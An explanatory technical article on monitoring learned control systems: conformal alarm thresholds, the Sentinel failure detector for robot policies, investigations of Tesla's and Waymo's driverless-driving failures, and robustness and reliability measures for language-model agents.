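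Another drawback of disagreement is that it can cause false alarms in control. If a drone can pass a tree on either side, some networks may steer left and others right, and U will be large although every answer is safe. Policies that are random by design have the same problem, because repeated samples for one input can differ widely when nothing is wrong.

### Choosing the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold with a guarantee about false alarms. Engineers collect n runs in which all went well and compute a score for each. They choose a tolerated false alarm rate δ, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold, where

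k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is that a new normal run will exceed the threshold with probability at most δ.

The proof requires the n old runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With n = 50 and δ = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest calibration score. The new run triggers an alarm only if it ranks first or second among 51, which happens with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. This result holds whatever the score measures and however it is distributed, even if the score is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

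A small calibration set limits how low a false alarm rate engineers can guarantee. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only a rate of at most 1/11, about 9%, and a 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 50 runs and δ = 5%, there is roughly a 28% chance that the threshold they get has a true false alarm rate above 5%.

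Distribution shift is a more serious problem because it breaks exchangeability. If the calibration runs took place in daylight and the new run takes place at dusk, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms by day. If dusk raises every score by one standard deviation without harming the robot, the false alarm rate rises to 26%. If dusk lowers the scores by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.4%, and the monitor will probably miss real failures as well. The guarantee therefore lapses in the unfamiliar conditions for which engineers installed the monitor. Even in familiar conditions, where the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never sounded would satisfy it without detecting any failures.

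### From benchmark scores to alarms per hour

Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another common measure, often written FPR95, is the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of shifted inputs.

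A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for normal and shifted inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 95% of shifted inputs also flags 5% of normal inputs at an AUROC of 0.99, and about 25% at an AUROC of 0.95.

Even the better detector raises mostly false alarms when shifted inputs are rare. If 1 camera frame in 10,000 is shifted, a million frames contain 100 shifted ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the 999,900 normal frames, which is 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. A camera running at 10 Hz takes 36,000 frames an hour, so the detector would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

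This calculation treats every frame as a separate event, which is wrong for a vehicle. One shifted frame in 10,000 could mean ten minutes of fog in about 1,700 hours of driving. Those ten minutes contain 6,000 frames, and the monitor only has to catch a few of the early ones. Engineers can therefore filter the alarm over time, for example by requiring five alarming frames in a row. If false alarms occurred independently, five in a row would happen about once every 90 hours. Over the 1,700 hours, there would be about 19 false alarms and one real patch of fog, so about 5% of alarms would be real instead of 0.2%. Waiting for the fifth frame delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres.

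False alarms also cluster in time. If low sun causes them, 1,800 falsely flagged frames might come as 18 spells of ten seconds each, and the filter would remove none of them. Misses cluster for the same reason. A per-frame error rate is therefore hard to use without knowing how long the errors last. Alarms per hour of driving, or per rollout, are closer to what a driver or a robot's owner will experience.

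### Predicting failure with Sentinel

All the scores above measure whether an input or output looks unusual. But a policy often copes with unusual inputs, and the user wants to know whether the robot will fail. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel that tries to detect failure directly. They tested it on diffusion policies, which produce a chunk of future actions by refining random noise step by step.

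Sentinel runs two detectors side by side. One of them, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), uses the fact that successive chunks overlap. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions, executes 8, and then predicts 16 more. The last 8 actions of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one are plans for the same moments. If the policy is working well, the two plans should roughly agree. Comparing one sampled plan with another would cause false alarms, since the policy may have two good routes and pick a different one each time. STAC therefore draws a batch of plans at each decision and measures the distance D between the two distributions. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose squared form is

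MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and k is a function that is large for similar plans. The distance is zero if the batches have the same distribution. Sentinel adds up the distances over the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

An alarm sounds when η, the running sum of the distances, exceeds the threshold. Using the sum catches a policy that jitters slightly throughout a run, which a threshold on each single distance might miss. Because the distances are never negative, η cannot fall, so a run that ends below the threshold never crossed it. Conformal calibration therefore needs only the final score from each run to bound the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run, and the frames within a run need not be exchangeable.

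STAC cannot catch a robot that fails without behaving erratically, such as by putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. The other detector handles these cases. It sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues argue that a stalled robot can wait that long, whereas an erratic one may be about to hit something.

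In a simulated task called Close Box, two mobile robots close a box together. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Agia and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores in 50 familiar runs and compared the detectors on the unfamiliar boxes.

| Detector, on unfamiliar boxes | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs without one | Mean time to alarm |
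|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the policy's own image features | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| Similarity of features from CLIP, a general image model | 100% | 0% | 8.2 s |
| Spread of the policy's sampled actions | 28% | 100% | 17.3 s |
| Diffusion training loss on the policy's own actions | 100% | 94% | 14.5 s |
| STAC with MMD | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 69% | 95% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o) | 100% | 90% | 14.3 s |

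Both feature-similarity detectors raised an alarm on every run with an unfamiliar box, including all those in which the robots closed it, so they detected unfamiliar boxes perfectly but were useless for predicting failure. That result is specific to the task. In PushT, where a policy pushes a T-shaped block into place, feature similarity predicted failure well because unfamiliar states and failures happened to coincide.

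STAC's advantage also depends on the task. On Close Box, the diffusion loss did about as well. In PushT, where several different movements can be right, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy (the average of the table's two percentages) above 90%. Agia and colleagues also added a comparison over time to some of the rival scores, but this helped only marginally in PushT. Comparing single plans instead of distributions gave worse results than the rival methods. The gain came from combining the comparison over time with the use of distributions.

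Combining the two detectors helps only if a robot fails in both ways. Across all Close Box runs, familiar and unfamiliar, STAC alone classified 96% correctly and Sentinel 91%, because most of these failures were erratic and GPT-4o mainly added false alarms. When Agia and colleagues chose conditions in which the robots mostly stalled or drifted, STAC caught 44% of failures and Sentinel caught 93%, but false alarms rose by seven points. An engineer who doesn't know in advance how a robot will fail has good reason to accept the extra false alarms. However, two detectors with 5% false alarm rates each can together reach 10%, so the guarantee for STAC does not apply to Sentinel as a whole.

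Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a physical robot pushing a chair. It detected all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful ones. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% for the detection rate and 2% to 40% for the false alarm rate. They had calibrated STAC on 10 successful runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Sentinel raised its alarm after 9.6 seconds on average, and Agia and colleagues describe it as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them.

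Sentinel should in principle work on VLA models, because many of them output action chunks and STAC needs only repeated samples of those chunks, not access to activations. Agia and colleagues left monitoring of these larger policies to future work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel alongside a method that traces a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them. Another approach is to train a detector on labelled examples of success and failure. Agia and colleagues cite a vision-language model that other researchers fine-tuned this way on around 100,000 human-labelled trajectories. Sentinel avoids that labelling effort and is not limited to the kinds of failure that someone has already recorded. Any of these detectors can respond to one kind of problem and miss another, as the uncertainty score in *Confidence-Gated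 Robot Autonomy* did, so each needs to be tested on the type of failure it is supposed to catch.

### Fallback control

An alarm prevents nothing unless a safe response follows. In the simplest arrangement, a second controller takes over:

u = π(x) if the score is below the threshold, and u = π_b(x) otherwise

where π is the learned policy and π_b is the fallback, perhaps a conventional controller that brakes or lands. The arrangement assumes that the machine is still in a state from which π_b can recover. A hovering drone has many such states, and a drone one metre from a wall at full speed has none.

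For a car, the assumption depends on distance. At 30 metres per second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/2a = 75 metres to stop. The five-frame filter adds 12 metres. If the fallback is a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the total rises by another 45 metres to 132. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, an alarm that sounds when an obstacle comes into view is too late with or without the human. The monitor has to react to the fog itself, early enough for the car to slow down before an obstacle appears.

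The fallback must also work in the conditions that set off the alarm. A drone that uses a camera to hold its position cannot safely hover when that camera fails. A separate sensor, such as radar, removes the dependence on the camera but adds cost and weight. The fallback must also be safe when the alarm is false, as most alarms may be. A robot arm can usually freeze without harm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. The car's designers therefore have a strong reason to raise the alarm threshold, which makes the system detect real problems later and less often.

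### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses a monitor of this kind on public roads, with the human driver as the fallback. FSD relies only on cameras to detect its surroundings. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what it calls a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when camera visibility is poor.

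The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crash reports. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes with missing or late alerts, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

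The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was also concerned about the updated system.

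Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD met glare or fog and warned the driver in time. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's crash data may have led to under-reporting. It is also unclear from the crashes whether the score, the threshold or the alert was at fault. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the missing figures, including the monitor's thresholds, its counts of true alarms, false alarms and misses, and the time from an obstruction coming into view to its detection and then to the alert. The agency also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether misses increased as a result. Even a monitor with a perfect score and threshold would fail if the driver did not notice the warning, and the agency also asks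 about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports Tesla's position that FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. But NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether that is accurate. Drivers who believe the post have less reason to stay ready to take over, even though the system depends on them to do so.

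Outsiders can check little of Tesla's evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire reply, so no public version exists. Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it more time for some of them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in October, describes the EA26002 investigation as ongoing.

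## Rare conditions and the record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders have no comparable figure for Tesla's degradation detection system. Anyone can use Waymo's mileage to estimate how often its cars crash, but it is much weaker evidence of how they behave in rare conditions, such as a flooded road.

### How many miles are enough

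If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 0.6% bound for ABot-M0's 500 simulated episodes without a failure. For a rare condition, n is the number of times the car has met it. If a car comes to a flooded road once every million miles, it meets about 100 floods in 100 million miles, and even a perfect record on them is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3% per flood.

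Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treat each mile as a trial. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of death-free miles needed to show a rate no worse than that is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

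A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough.

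Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this reasoning assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A software update breaks that assumption. Strictly, the new version has driven no miles, and the old miles count only if engineers can show that the update made nothing worse. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks. Each version then covers 20 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on that version's fatality rate is 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate.

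### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure, but the total covers many software versions. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Chance alone cannot explain that gap, since the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99% if the benchmark is treated as exact.

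Most of the uncertainty is in the benchmark. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires from every operator, and they include crashes that were another driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, on surface streets only, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust for time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be lower.

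The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, provides a more independent check. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute took the crash reports that operators filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and non-crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 a typical driver would have reported to the police. It kept 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below the human one.

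| City | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% (small sample) |
| All areas covered | −82% | −68% |

The columns cover different crashes in different years. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own figure. But the large gap in San Francisco suggests that a city-level percentage depends heavily on which crashes researchers include and how they build the benchmark.

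IIHS mainly criticizes the federal data. Operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies. Even the IIHS result relies on Waymo's mileage and on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. IIHS concludes that the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

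This is consistent with the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, and an empty car that ends up in a creek doesn't add to the injury count.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles running its driving software.

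The software detected the danger but wrongly slowed the car instead of stopping it. Waymo's filing leaves the field for the cause blank, so outsiders cannot tell why. The defect was specific to faster roads, where a stationary car is itself a hazard, so the designers may have been reluctant to let the car stop there.

NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the permanent remedy as still under development. In the meantime, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive. On 20 May, Atlanta flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger describes getting stuck three times in one ride, the second time after the car drove into the water at normal speed.

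That detail is consistent with a car that never detected the water, which would be a different fault from the one in San Antonio. But a passenger could not distinguish this from a car whose software detected the water and kept driving. Waymo did say that it would improve the cars' ability to detect flash floods as well as to avoid them.

Floods also violate the assumption that trials are independent, because every car in a city runs much the same software and one storm affects many of them. In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

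### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also filed by Waymo, attributes this to a software rule against holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. While the car waited, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus and moved it on to clear the path.

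The rule was poorly specified because it could override the duty to remain stopped. It had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Then the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the new predictions began to trigger the rule beside stopped buses. Miles driven before that release were therefore no evidence of how the cars would behave around school buses after it.

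Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after the fix, including one on 12 January 2026 in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. On this preliminary account, the worker's wrong answer was the immediate cause, and the rule about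 priority vehicles played no apparent part.

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after the fix. This is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the fix failed. The rate of violations could have fallen even though most came later, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. The later violations may also have other causes, as in Austin.

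Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. If it also reported how many stopped school buses its cars had met, the rule of three could give an upper bound on the violation rate. With no violations, that bound would be 0.1% for 3,000 encounters and 1% for 300. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also undercount violations, since someone has to record each violation and act on it. The case that Waymo's own monitoring found in September 2025 never led to a citation.

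### Which failures an OOD alarm could catch

An out-of-distribution alarm is most useful when the input is unfamiliar and the rest of the software has missed it. If the Atlanta car did not detect the water, a separate monitor might have caught it in time, provided its score responded to standing water and not to every wet road.

In San Antonio, the software had already flagged the water, so another alarm would have helped little. The fault was in how the software responded, and Waymo could have made the existing flood detection trigger a full stop.

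The autumn school bus failures would probably not have set off an OOD alarm. A stopped school bus is an ordinary sight, and the software had recognised it well enough to stop. Waymo found the problem by counting how often its cars passed buses and noticing an increase. Engineers might have found it sooner by replaying recorded bus encounters through the old and new releases and comparing the decisions, although it is unclear from the filing whether Waymo did this. In the January case the car did ask for help, as a good alarm should make it do, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer.

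### Keeping the car out of conditions it cannot handle

Developers can also reduce failures without improving the driving software, by narrowing the operational design domain. If c stands for a condition such as flooding, the overall failure rate is

P(failure) = Σ P(c)·P(failure | c)

Better software lowers P(failure | c), the probability of failure in condition c, while restricting the operating domain lowers P(c), the probability of meeting that condition. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Suppose that 1 trip in 100,000 meets a flooded road and that the car drives into the water in half of those cases. This would happen about 2.5 times a week. A weather rule that prevented 90% of the encounters would reduce that to about once a month with the same software.

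Waymo's interim flood remedy worked this way, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Its weakness is that someone has to know when the condition is present. The Atlanta flood arrived before the official advisory, and Waymo did not answer the Journal-Constitution's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

A geographic limit is easier to enforce. When Waymo recalled cars in June for entering closed freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving as an interim remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA. In November, three of its cars entered another closed zone near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, noting that the latest incidents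 had followed corrective action and an earlier restriction. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. Waymo's crash comparison cannot show this because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

After a series of violations, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025, asking the company to stop operating in the district while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo would have lost some daytime business under this time-based limit. But the limit would have prevented the January violation, which happened at 7:55 in the morning, and would not have depended on anyone recognising the bus's signals correctly.

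## Unfamiliar conditions for language model agents

Waymo could keep its cars away from floods and construction zones because an engineer can name those conditions and usually find out where they are. Developers of language model agents cannot draw up a comparable list of conditions to avoid. They train their models on very large text collections that they seldom disclose. For most commercial models, a measure of distance from the training data therefore fails the first two carry-over tests, definition and access.

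Researchers approximate unfamiliar conditions for language model agents by writing new tasks and keeping them private, altering tasks that the agent already completes, or choosing tasks that postdate the model's training data, such as newly reported software bugs. These methods make memorised answers less useful, but they don't measure how far a task is from the training data. A new bug, for example, may closely resemble thousands of old ones. Altered tasks have a practical advantage, because anyone who can send requests to a model can compare the agent's results on the original and altered versions.

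### Altering one part of a task

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the history from earlier work, and the descriptions of its tools. Each was altered in three ways, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or replacing something true with something false, which makes twelve families of alterations. One language model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each affected only one element and left the task solvable. If an alteration removed something essential, a simulated user supplied it when the agent asked.

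The experiment tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon consists of long jobs across several software applications, and each run is scored as either a success or a failure. The relative loss is (C − P)/C, where C is the score on the original tasks and P is the score on the altered ones.

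| Model | APEX-Agents, original | Altered | Toolathlon, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

All ten models did worse on the altered tasks, and the average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents and lost 46.6% of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has almost the same general capability rating, lost 4.4%. The figures for single models are rough because each model attempted each original task only once. For example, a Toolathlon score of 32% is 8 successes in 25 tasks, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%.

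The third carry-over test is whether such losses predict failures in use, and the evidence is discouraging. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but if robustness in a simulated bank does not predict robustness in other office software, it probably won't predict much about a real bank either.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divided 15 models' accuracy under each kind of change by their normal accuracy, and capped the ratio at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when the researchers changed data formats and parameter names, or made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. However, rewording the instructions lowered many models' accuracy.

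The two studies are compatible. Reformatting a table preserves its information, and a failed tool call usually returns an error that the agent can respond to. But many of the changes in AgentPerturb removed or falsified information without an error message. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. They averaged 0.979 on unaltered tasks and did worst, averaging 0.455, when the researchers altered what the tools returned.

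Xu and colleagues also found that a false tool description lowered the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by 21 percentage points, while adding or removing a tool lowered it by about 5. They suggest this is because the misdescribed tool still runs, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a net loss of four tasks out of 19, compared with one task in each of the other two groups.

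Web agents can fail when the interface changes, even if the information stays the same. In *LoWAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the best results on ordinary web pages, with a success rate near 80%, but fell below 20% when the researchers disrupted the interface. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a way to isolate one possible cause by renaming an agent's tools and changing nothing else. Any drop in success then measures how much the agent relied on the names.

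In at least one case, researchers have applied domain randomisation, a method from robotics, directly to agents. It varies the training conditions at random so that a policy cannot depend on any one of them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports that this training closed about 27% of the gap between clean and perturbed performance for a tool-using model with three billion parameters. The model also improved on a type of perturbation that the training had not included. MemoryVLA++, by contrast, got worse at unfamiliar starting states after similar training.

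### Robots with a language model as planner

*Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a fixed script as the planner for a robot arm under injected faults. Each planner had 75 runs under the same conditions. The script succeeded in 64% of its runs and the language model in 44%.

All of the difference came from 15 pairs of runs in which the injected fault was a corrupted planner output. The script succeeded in all 15 and the language model in none. In the other 60 pairs, which had physical or perceptual faults or no fault at all, the two planners had the same outcome in every pair, with 33 successes and 27 failures. *Alpha* concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under physical disturbance. A more cautious reading is that these faults hardly tested planning. Since two such different planners succeeded and failed in the same pairs, the outcome probably depended on the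 arm and its skills.

Other studies suggest that a language model plans better when a conventional planner constrains it. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) reports pick-and-place trials on a physical four-legged robot. A language model alone succeeded in 50% of trials, a planner that follows formal rules in 30%, and the two combined in 100%. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026), the language model alone often failed on long tasks despite up to 20 retries, for instance by walking to the wrong place, while a hybrid reached 91.3%. These percentages compare planners on the same tasks, so they do not measure how much an unfamiliar condition lowers any one planner's success rate.

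### Succeeding on every attempt

A single run per task also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Researchers call the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts pass^k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, pass^k equals pᵏ. An agent with a 90% success rate therefore has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Pass^k differs from pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is far higher.

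With c successes in n attempts at a task, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula is correct on average over many tasks and very unstable for one. With ten attempts, it gives 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for anything less.

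Two agents that both average a 90% success rate can differ in pass^8, the probability of solving a task in all eight runs. Pass^8 is 43% if the agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, but 90% if it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. Retrying helps with occasional failures but not with tasks that the agent never solves.

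*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) has an example of the second pattern. On tasks where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right on all three attempts or on none. On another group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. That result alone is not evidence of dependence between attempts, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a pass^3 of only 0.8%.

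Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The value is 1 for a task the agent always or never completes, 0.64 at a 90% success rate and 0 at 50%. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and still found low consistency in all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The measure has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score.

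### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures success against the length of a task. It uses mostly software tasks that people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes around eight attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

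where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. Those two points give b ≈ 0.53, and extrapolating the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds. The curve may well not hold that far out, but the extrapolation shows why a long 50% horizon is compatible with poor reliability on short tasks.

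The estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR later put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the task set could do little to bound its ability from above.

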